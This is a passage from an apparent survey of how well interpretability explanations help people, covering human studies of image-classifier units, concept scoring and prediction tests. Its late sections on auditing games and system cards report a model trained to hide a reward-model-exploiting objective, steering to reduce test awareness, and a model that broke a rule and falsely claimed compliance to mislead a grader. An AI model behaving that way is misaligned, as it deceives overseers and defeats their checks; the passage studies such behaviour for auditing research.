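A second reply is that some of the disagreement is harmless. Seven Copenhagen features in a row and one Copenhagen feature that acts over several layers can describe the same process, and the shorter description is easier to read. This is reasonable for repeated features, but not for the Denmark example, where the shorter graph leaves out a step that the answer depends on.

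Lindsey and colleagues more modestly treat their graphs as hypotheses and their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist. On that reading, a graph doesn't have to be the only correct one, but each claim taken from it needs its own support. For the Dallas prompt, the swap to California supports the claim that features for the state influence the answer. The number of steps and the exact list of features depend much more on the transcoder, so they deserve less weight unless they also appear in a graph built with a different transcoder.

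## Can people tell what an internal unit responds to?

Most of the graphs in the last section rely on names like "Texas" or "wheel", which people choose by looking at the inputs that activate a unit or feature most strongly. A plausible name can be wrong. For example, researchers mistook one addition feature for a detector of totals ending in 5. To measure how well people understand what a unit responds to, researchers show them an explanation of the unit, then two new inputs, and ask which input activates the unit more.

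### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to run this test on intermediate layers. They used Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and treated each channel as a unit. A trial had four steps:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible.
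2. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme.
3. The participant picked the one that activates the unit strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed the right answer.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The reference images were real photographs in some trials and synthetic in others. Feature visualization, the search for an image that excites a unit (covered in an earlier section), produced the synthetic images. A control condition had no reference images, to test whether people could choose correctly from the two new photographs alone.

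In the main experiment, with ten people, accuracy was close to chance without reference images, 82% with synthetic ones and 92% with photographs. If people either recognise the right photograph or guess, an accuracy of p means they recognised it in 2p − 1 of the trials, which gives 64% for synthetic images and 84% for photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered nearly four seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that earlier researchers had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

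Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline. To the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, they reply that the purpose is to explain how a network behaves on real inputs. But a participant can match photographs for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most of the photographs that activate it show cows in a field. Someone who thinks the unit detects cows will still usually pick the right photograph. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

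### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. If the photograph shows a cow on grass and the unit responds to the grass, someone who thinks the unit detects cows would wrongly choose the copy with the cow visible and the grass covered.

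The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested units from nine layers of the same network. The results were:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

People do better than chance without any explanation because some parts of a photograph matter to many units. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. With the reference images, people scored about 7 points higher than without them and about 4 points higher than either rule. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the small gain.

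Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much seeing it improves people's accuracy. By this measure, synthetic images added roughly 30 points in the first task and 7 in the second. The gap suggests that much of the success in the first task came from matching whole scenes. They also propose checking whether different people read an explanation the same way, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the covering task, kappa never rose above 0.40, and people who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little with one another.

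Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that synthetic images were better for this, although they were expected to be because they can show an eye without the dog's face that usually surrounds it. The test is imprecise, though, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what a unit responds to. People also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

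### Larger and newer networks

We might expect units to be clearer in larger networks. If a small network uses superposition to represent many features with few units, a larger one has room to give more of those features their own unit.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt (89 million). Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each unit.

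With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Neither size nor training data raised it. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine networks, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had clearer synthetic images than the ordinary version, but these still helped far less than photographs. All nine networks are small by current standards. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test the largest networks available at the time, though they thought these were unlikely to change the results.

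The more important result is that people did much worse when the task was made slightly harder. In the original task, the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the networks, the researchers instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic reference images, it dropped almost to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that were easiest with the most extreme test photographs did not reliably stay easy.

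A unit may respond to something different at lower activations, which the reference images could not have revealed. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of high values. That isn't conclusive, since a unit could respond to two unrelated things with overlapping strengths. Either way, people who had seen the images that activate a unit most strongly knew little about how it responds to the other 99%, which the network also uses the unit to process.

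### Synthetic images that look more natural

*VITAL* presents a way of making synthetic images that might close the gap with photographs. It makes an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real image patches that excite a unit, rather than pushing that unit's activation as high as possible.

In the main user study, 58 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures made for ten inner neurons matched real image crops that activate them. Pictures from the new method received a 4 or 5 far more often than those from MACO, an older method. However, an exact copy of a crop would also merit a 5 without adding any information about the neuron. The new method is designed to reproduce the look of such crops, so its higher ratings partly reflect that design.

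The volunteers also described some pictures in their own words, which is harder without hints. According to a program that compares meanings, their descriptions were closer to the right word for the new pictures than for the older methods' pictures. But these pictures represented whole classes, such as espresso, and the volunteers were not asked to name an inner neuron this way.

A second study had people choose between options instead of giving ratings. For nine inner neurons of a ResNet-50, 42 people chose correctly 95% of the time with the new pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those of a standard method from 2017. If each person saw three pictures per method, as the design suggests, the difference between 95% and 87% is ten answers out of 126. With the same 2017 method, people scored 82% in the first task above and 67% in the covering task, so these questions were probably easier.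 The study also left out real photographs, the baseline that synthetic images had failed to beat.

### Learned concepts instead of channels

Better pictures of a channel are of limited help if it responds to several unrelated things. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) changed the units instead. They put a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only what the autoencoder's features, which they call concepts, pass on. The other layers are designed so that researchers can divide a concept's activation exactly among the pixels of a photograph and highlight the ones responsible.

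They randomly chose 100 concepts from an early layer of one such network, 100 from a late layer, and 30 ordinary channels at each depth. Each display showed the ten photographs that most activated one concept or channel, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it seemed. The 38 people who finished the survey each saw 46 of the 460 displays, so only about four people rated each display. Participants rated the concepts far more interpretable than the channels at both depths.

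This is direct human evidence that sparse-autoencoder features are easier to make sense of than single units, at least in an image classifier. It is weaker than evidence from a forced-choice task, because a rating has no right answer and no chance level. People can agree that ten photographs have something in common and still fail to predict whether an eleventh belongs with them.

As a control, the survey also showed each concept without highlighting to a different group. Highlighting raised the ratings, by about half a point for early concepts. One early concept that responded to backgrounds gained 3 points, and one for upward-facing curves gained 2.5. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot this effect only for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, which probably exaggerates it. With so few raters, some of those concepts will have scored low by chance, and a second group would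 have rated them higher even without highlighting.

### Early and late layers

The experiments give little support for a general rule that late units, which tend to respond to objects, are easier to recognise than early ones, which respond to stripes, colours and textures. Borowski and colleagues found reasonably high accuracy in most layers. In the covering task, the researchers' example of an easy unit came from the eighth of the nine layers and their example of a hard one from the second, but accuracy varied so much between units that these two examples are weak evidence for such a rule.

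The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues has the most data. In most of the nine networks, a layer's depth was not substantially correlated with how well people recognised its units. The exceptions were the two networks trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with captions, where units in later layers were clearly easier to recognise than those in early ones. The same designs trained on the smaller collection showed much weaker correlations, so the researchers suggest that training on very large collections makes later layers more interpretable and early ones less so. Captions describe objects more often than textures, so the kind of training may matter as well as the amount.

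Early layers may also be hard to interpret partly because of how researchers present them. Ten photographs that all contain an upward-facing curve may have nothing else in common, and a viewer who sees only the whole photographs has to find the curve unaided. This would explain why highlighting helped most with early concepts.

### Replacing people with automatic scores

Testing people is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their task would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The largest transcoder in the last section had 30 million features, and one person spending a minute on each would need 57 years of nonstop work. For language models, researchers therefore mostly use another language model as the judge.

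*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples of when it activates, a scorer uses the description to make predictions, and the results for many features are combined into one figure. Two kinds of prediction are common:

- In simulation, which Bills and others at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer reads the description and a text, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token.
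- In detection, which Paulo and others at EleutherAI introduced in 2024, the scorer only has to say which excerpts activate the feature. Together with the use of open models, this cut the cost about 150-fold.

Detection is close to the task that Borowski and colleagues gave people, with a written description instead of reference images, so it needs the same control. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the data used for such scores. As a hypothetical example, if the excerpts that activate a feature are longer than the others, a scorer can tell them apart by length, regardless of the description. Running the scorer again without the description and subtracting that score from the original would reveal this, just as the condition without reference images revealed that people could reach 60% in the covering task unaided.

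In other procedures, a judge rates how interpretable a unit is instead of making a prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) had GPT-4o read the texts that most strongly activated each of 100 randomly chosen features, describe the feature, and score its interpretability. It also compared GPT-4o's annotations with people's. Even if the two agreed completely, the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues found with images would remain, because a judge who sees only the strongest examples, human or not, learns nothing about the weaker ones.

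Some automatic scores match human judgement better than others. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Biessmann and Refiano in which automatic measures of explanation quality did not match people's rankings. Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither how concentrated a unit's response is within an image nor how rarely the unit is active reliably predicted which units people would find easy.

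A more elaborate score did better. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a separate image model, DINOv2, which gives every pixel of a photograph a vector describing what is there. For concept k and photograph I, they average these vectors over the highlighted pixels to get a summary E_k(I). The consistency of the concept is then

consistency_k = Σ S_k(I)·S_k(J)·cos(E_k(I), E_k(J)), summed over pairs of different photographs I and J

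where S_k(I) is the concept's share of activation on photograph I, and the cosine is 1 when two summaries point the same way. The final score subtracts what a concept with random highlighting would get. If a concept highlights a helmet in every photograph, the summaries will be similar and the score high. If it highlights a helmet in one and a dog's ear in the next, the score will be low.

The rank correlation between this score and each person's ratings of late-layer concepts was positive for all 38 people, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. This is good agreement for a score that needs no human labels, but the comparison covers only one depth of one network. The ratings are also people's impressions, and nobody tested whether concepts with high scores are easier to predict.

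### From preferred inputs to decisions

A person who always picks the right photograph in a forced-choice test knows which inputs activate a unit, but not how later layers use its output. Someone could pass this test on each of the button and key channels from the section on relevance without learning that these channels could have opposite effects on the same label.

The units that people recognise most easily are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Borowski and colleagues note that Morcos and others suggested that easily understood units play a smaller role in a network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found an extreme case when they deleted concepts in order of their contribution to the answer. In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts were active on every photograph and contributed to every decision. The researchers suspect that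 these concepts represent an average of all images. A forced-choice test is poorly suited to them because no photograph leaves them inactive.

To explain a network's decision, people need to know how much each concept raised or lowered the score, as well as what the concept is. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could divide the score for each label exactly among the concepts when one of their networks mistook basketball for volleyball. The concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had raised both scores, while others had raised only one. People who recognised a ball concept from its pictures would still not have known that it contributed to the confusion.

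## Do internal explanations help people predict and check decisions?

People who understand how a classifier works should be able to use that understanding, for example to predict its label for a new picture, work out why it mislabeled an earlier one, or judge when to overrule it.

### Predicting the model's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a prediction test that later researchers have reused. Each participant goes through three rounds, and each round has two parts:

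1. Study some pictures together with the classifier's label for each one and, in most groups, an explanation of that label.
2. Look at new pictures with no label and no explanation, and guess how the classifier will label them.

In the second part, the right answer is whatever the classifier outputs, even when the classifier is wrong. The explanations are hidden then because some would give the answer away. For example, a lens applied to one of a language model's last layers usually shows the word the model is about to produce, so a person could copy it without understanding the model.

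Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who saw explanations by the accuracy of people who saw none, and call the result utility. If 60% of guesses are right without explanations and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25. A utility below 1 means the explanations made people's guesses less accurate.

They recruited 1,150 people online to test six kinds of saliency map. After removing uncooperative participants, they had 30 people per group and eight groups for each of three sets of pictures. One of the two remaining groups saw no explanation, and the other saw a control map of whatever stands out in a picture, whichever classifier is looking at it. Average accuracy over the three rounds was:

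| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

The husky classifier relied on the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. A heatmap over the snow makes this simple flaw easy to spot, and Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points. The maps also helped, though less, with leaf classification, which is hard for non-experts.

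None of the six methods helped with the third set, in which the classifier had mislabelled half the pictures. People scored only a little above 50% with or without a heatmap, and they could have scored 50% by simply naming the right object each time. If a classifier mistakes one animal for another, a heatmap over the animal doesn't show which of the animal's features caused the mistake.

This fits another of Colin and colleagues' findings, that standard measures of faithfulness, such as how far the score drops when the most important pixels are removed, did not predict which maps would help people. Measures of how complex a map is, or how hard it is to tell what the highlighted area contains, better predicted where the maps would fail. An explanation built from internal concepts could do better in these cases if it showed people what the network had detected as well as where.

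### The same test with internal concepts

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, gave this test to people who saw explanations based on a classifier's internal features. The features in this case are the units that feed the network's last step, which adds up weighted unit values to get a score for each label. For each picture, the method:

1. Ranks the units by how much they add to the score of the label the classifier chose.
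2. Adds their contributions to the scores of all labels, starting with the largest, and stops as soon as the chosen label is ahead.
3. Blurs parts of the picture until one of the selected units falls below a threshold, and draws a box around the blurred region. It repeats this for each selected unit.

The third step is an intervention, so the box marks something that the unit depends on. But the box can also include irrelevant surroundings, and blurring can itself disturb the network.

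The second step keeps the explanation short, but it can leave out units that nearly changed the decision. Suppose three units add 3, 2 and 1 to the score for "dog" and 1, 4 and 0 to the score for "cat". The classifier chooses "dog" by 6 to 5. The first unit alone puts "dog" ahead by 3 to 1, so the method stops there and leaves out the second unit, which adds 2 more points to "cat" than to "dog".

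Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people and kept the 465 who passed their checks. Each person worked on one pair of animals, studying 5, 10 and then 15 pictures and guessing the label of 7 new ones after each round. ACE and CRAFT, the other two methods in the comparison, also look for concepts in a network's activations. Average accuracy was:

| What people studied | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
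|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency map (control) | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

With huskies and wolves, VisionLogic's explanations raised accuracy by 17 points, and the VisionLogic group did significantly better than every other group. With otters and beavers, it significantly beat the ACE and CRAFT groups but not the group without explanations (p = 0.16). The group without explanations was already right 89% of the time, so the highest possible utility was 1.12, and VisionLogic reached 1.10. Only 18 people in this part of the study used VisionLogic, so a larger study might well find a significant gain. The foxes were meant to test whether people could understand the classifier's failures. Every explanation lowered average accuracy on them, though not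 significantly.

The results therefore resemble those for heatmaps, with a clear gain when the classifier has a simple flaw and none when people try to understand its mistakes. In the earlier study, Grad-CAM gave a slightly larger gain on huskies and wolves, 21 points compared with 17 for VisionLogic. This doesn't show that Grad-CAM is better, because the two studies used different participants and differed in other ways. But VisionLogic's result gives no evidence that internal explanations beat input-level ones.

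This study alone can't settle the question, because it is unclear what the control group saw. Geng and colleagues call the control a "bottom-up" saliency map, the term Colin and colleagues used for their uninformative map. But the method in the paper Geng and colleagues cite for it computes maps from the classifier's own gradients. Those maps would count as input-level explanations, though not especially good ones. In Colin and colleagues' husky test, plain gradient maps had a utility of 1.06, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM.

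Participants in the VisionLogic groups saw only boxes drawn on photographs. The boxes came from internal units, but to a viewer they look much like a heatmap with hard edges. The study therefore tested whether internal units can help choose which regions to show people, not whether people benefit from learning about the units themselves.

### Explaining a model's mistakes

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed people much more of a network's internal state. The tool was used with recurrent networks that update a vector of 256 numbers after each word. It collects these vectors from the training texts and groups them into 40 clusters, or states. The user sees a diagram of the states and the transitions between them, with common phrases for each state. For a single sentence, the tool lists the states in order and shows the label the network would have given if the text had stopped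 after each word.

The sequence follows the order of the words, not the layers. Wang and colleagues suggest the method could be adapted to transformers by treating each layer's output as a state, but did not test this.

Twenty-eight graduate students with some machine-learning experience took part in the study. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which scores the importance of each word in the input. Participants spent up to half an hour exploring a network that either detected insincere questions or sorted news by topic. They then had ten minutes to explain five of the network's mistakes.

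| Average per person | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network's behaviour | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Mistakes explained correctly, out of 5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for a mistake | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for a mistake | 0.9 | 3.5 |

These differences are large for such a small study, and all the ones the researchers tested were statistically significant. The two groups took about the same time. Some DeepSeer users, but no LIME users, also described a process that word scores can't show. One explained that the network started to classify a story as sports when it read "football", but switched to world news at "UK" and stayed there.

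The comparison may have favoured DeepSeer for two reasons. First, the researchers determined the correct explanation of each mistake by examining the network's hidden states and training data. DeepSeer users could see a summary of those states, while LIME users could not, so DeepSeer users were more likely to describe a mistake as the researchers had. Second, DeepSeer displayed phrases that occur often in the network's mistakes and never in its correct answers. These phrases may account for part of the advantage, and someone could collect them without showing users any internal states. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off individual parts of the tool to find out which ones help.

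The participants did not seem to notice how well or badly they had done. The two groups' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly, although one group had explained more than twice as many mistakes. People who had each wrongly blamed three or four words were about as satisfied with their work as people who had wrongly blamed one. DeepSeer users found the work more mentally demanding (a median of 5 compared with 4 on a 7-point scale).

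Each person used only one tool, so had nothing to compare it with, and rated the whole session instead of each answer. A better test would record people's confidence in each answer and check whether they are right more often when they are more confident. Still, the result supports Barez and colleagues' advice not to judge explanations by people's opinions of them.

### A neurologist looks at a hidden layer

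When the stakes are high, people also need to know when to trust a prediction. *Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers*, an exploratory 2020 study by Nauta, van Putten and colleagues, examined a network that predicts whether patients in a coma after cardiac arrest will recover well. Wrongly predicting a poor outcome could lead doctors to stop treatment. The network has two hidden layers of 20 units and uses 42 measurements of a patient's brain waves. The study had data on 518 patients.

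The tool turns a hidden layer's activations into a map on which each patient is a dot and patients with similar activations are close together. The user circles two groups of dots. The tool then trains a small decision tree to tell the groups apart using the original measurements, and this tree is the explanation.

Only two people tried it, a neurologist and a machine-learning expert working together. They made several discoveries:

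- The main split on the map was between patients with good and poor predicted outcomes. A tree using 11 measurements familiar to neurologists reproduced it with 84% accuracy, mostly from the irregularity of the brain waves. Earlier medical research had found the same measurement to be the most informative.
- The patients with poor predicted outcomes formed two subgroups. They differed in a statistical property that neurologists can't see in a recording, so the neurologist could not say whether the distinction made medical sense.
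- The maps of the two layers looked alike, which suggested that the second layer was nearly redundant. When the researchers trained a network with only one hidden layer, it got 120 patients wrong instead of 111.
- Some patients had recovered well although the network had confidently predicted the opposite. The tool could not build a tree that separated them from patients whose poor outcome the network had predicted correctly.

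The third result is the most convincing, because the pair drew a conclusion from the maps that the researchers could then test. The last result matters most for treatment. Nauta and colleagues infer that some patients with similar measurements have different outcomes, and that the network should perhaps return "no safe prediction" for them. A tree limited to three successive questions may miss a difference that a more complex method would find, but a doctor would have good reason to be cautious with such patients.

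The study had no control group and did not measure whether the neurologist got better at predicting the network's answers or spotting bad ones. An explanation that agrees with medical knowledge is reassuring, but the agreement is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network. If the network is reasonably accurate, a tree trained to separate patients with good and poor predicted outcomes will tend to find medically sensible measurements, whatever happens inside the network.

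### How many concepts a person can handle

An explanation with more concepts can be more complete, but people may not be able to follow it. The studies so far give only indirect evidence of how many concepts people can follow, since none varied the number of concepts while keeping everything else the same.

Wang and colleagues chose 40 states for DeepSeer as a compromise between accuracy and effort. Of the 14 people who used the diagram, 11 found it useful, but three found it slightly overwhelming and one very overwhelming. Users could look up the few states that a sentence passed through, so they didn't have to learn all 40. All 14 found the word-by-word predictions useful, and these can be understood without the diagram. Nauta and colleagues set a stricter limit of at most three questions per patient in their trees.

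Explaining one decision usually takes far fewer concepts than predicting many. Geng and colleagues counted both for four image classifiers:

| Network | Units selected for a typical picture | Units selected for at least one picture of a typical class | Units that cover 80% of selections in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3 | 95 | 16 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 81 | 11 |
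| Swin | 7 | 133 | 23 |

An explanation with three units is easy to read. But a person might have to learn about 16 units to predict how ViT, a vision transformer, will handle new pictures of one class, and the classifier has a thousand classes. (Both unit counts are medians.) Some units also mean different things in different classes. One ResNet unit responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

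The numbers in the second column are small partly because the method stops adding units once the right label is ahead. Attribution graphs are much larger: the acronym graph from an earlier section had 55 nodes at the default setting. Researchers would normally sort the nodes into groups before reading the graph, so how much people can follow depends on how the nodes are grouped as well as how many there are.

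### Auditing games

Experts who audit a language model often don't know what they are looking for. To study this situation, Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams of researchers tried to discover it in a 2025 auditing game. The organisers knew the objective, so they could tell whether a team had found it.

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

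A team in such a game normally has several tools, so its success doesn't show how much the internal explanations contributed. To measure that, the organisers would need to compare many similar teams, some with the explanations and some without. Doing this with people is expensive, but AI agents can easily repeat the same audit as often as necessary.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of comparison to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the audited model, search its training data, examine sparse-autoencoder features or read NLA descriptions. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward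 models, not just identify the behaviours.

In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the unnecessary chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the descriptions then mentioned "known reward model biases". The benefit of the NLA depended on what training data the agent could search:

- With no training data, agents that had the NLA could find the hidden objective, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.
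- With all the training data, the NLA raised the success rate. Without it, agents tended to search the later stages of training and miss the invented documents, which came from the first stage.
- With only the first-stage data, the NLA didn't help. Agents that searched for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately.

Sparse-autoencoder features did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

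This is good evidence that an NLA can help an auditor, but the conditions were favourable in two respects. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA trained two thirds of the way up didn't mention reward models, though it did mention specific biases. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules they had inherited to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules gave it too little. This change seems reasonable, but it helps agents that have internal tools.

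It is also unclear whether the information in the descriptions came from the activations. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA drew out this knowledge. The words "Oxford study" could therefore have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation, as in the tests of privileged information in the section on verbalizers. This may not matter to an auditor, since either source points to the hidden objective.

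Most importantly, the benchmark tested AI agents, not people. An agent can read hundreds of repetitive, partly false descriptions without getting tired, and it may misjudge them in different ways than a person would. A person might do better by dismissing implausible claims, or worse by becoming attached to an early one. The results show that the descriptions contain useful clues, but not that an NLA would help human auditors find more hidden objectives.

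### Use in system cards

Developers have also begun to use internal explanations before they release a model. They report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Anthropic's use of internal explanations in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Auditors used NLAs to investigate unusual behaviour that other tests had revealed in Opus 4.6, including the replies in Russian and the misreported sum covered in an earlier section. They also used the steering described in that section to push the model's activations away from "this is a test" during nine safety tests. On six of them, the model showed almost no sign of suspecting a test even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced mentions of being tested in both the model's own text and the NLA's explanations.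 Auditors can use this steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

The Mythos Preview system card describes a training task that the model had to complete without using macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. Nothing it wrote explained why. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the work and meant the false line to mislead the grader.

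A reader could find the false declaration just by comparing it with the program. The NLA added a motive, which is much harder to confirm.

In these audits, people used the explanations to decide what to examine next, which is closer to practical use than any of the experiments above. But the published cases are mostly ones where the explanations led to a finding. They don't show how many false leads the auditors followed, or whether they would have found the same problems as quickly by reading the transcripts and searching the training data.

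### The comparison still needed

None of the experiments above compares good internal explanations with good input-level ones, and with no explanation, on the same task. Colin and colleagues left out internal concepts. Geng and colleagues left out strong heatmaps, and Wang and colleagues had no group without a tool. A study that filled this gap would randomly assign similar people to four groups:

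1. No explanation.
2. A plausible but uninformative explanation, such as a map of whatever stands out in the picture.
3. The best available input-level explanation.
4. An internal explanation that names the concepts and shows how they affected the answer.

All four groups should see the same examples and have the same amount of time and help. Help can matter a good deal. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 60 people who were not AI experts. Everyone saw the same kinds of input-level explanation, but one group could also ask a specially trained model questions about them. That group improved more than people who read about the explanations on their own, both in understanding and in choosing the best classifier from its explanations. If only the people given internal explanations had such help, any advantage they showed might come from the help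 rather than the explanations.

Participants would first predict the model's answers to new inputs, with the explanations hidden. They would then explain some of the model's mistakes. Researchers should cause these mistakes deliberately, for example by training a classifier to rely on snow, so that they know the correct explanation without relying on either kind of tool. Finally, participants would see new answers with the explanations and decide which answers to accept. Researchers should count correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected separately, because with a single accuracy score, someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 90%. Participants should also rate their confidence in each decision.

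The tasks must leave room for improvement, unlike the otters and beavers, and include some mistakes without a simple cause, since that is where both kinds of explanation have failed so far. The groups also need to be larger. In Geng and colleagues' husky test, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed per group is

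n ≈ 16·σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the study should be able to detect. This gives a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a 10-point difference, it requires 64 people per group, and for a 5-point difference, 256. The groups in the studies above had between 14 and 45 people, which is enough to find the large effect of revealing a simple flaw but probably too few to tell two good explanations apart.
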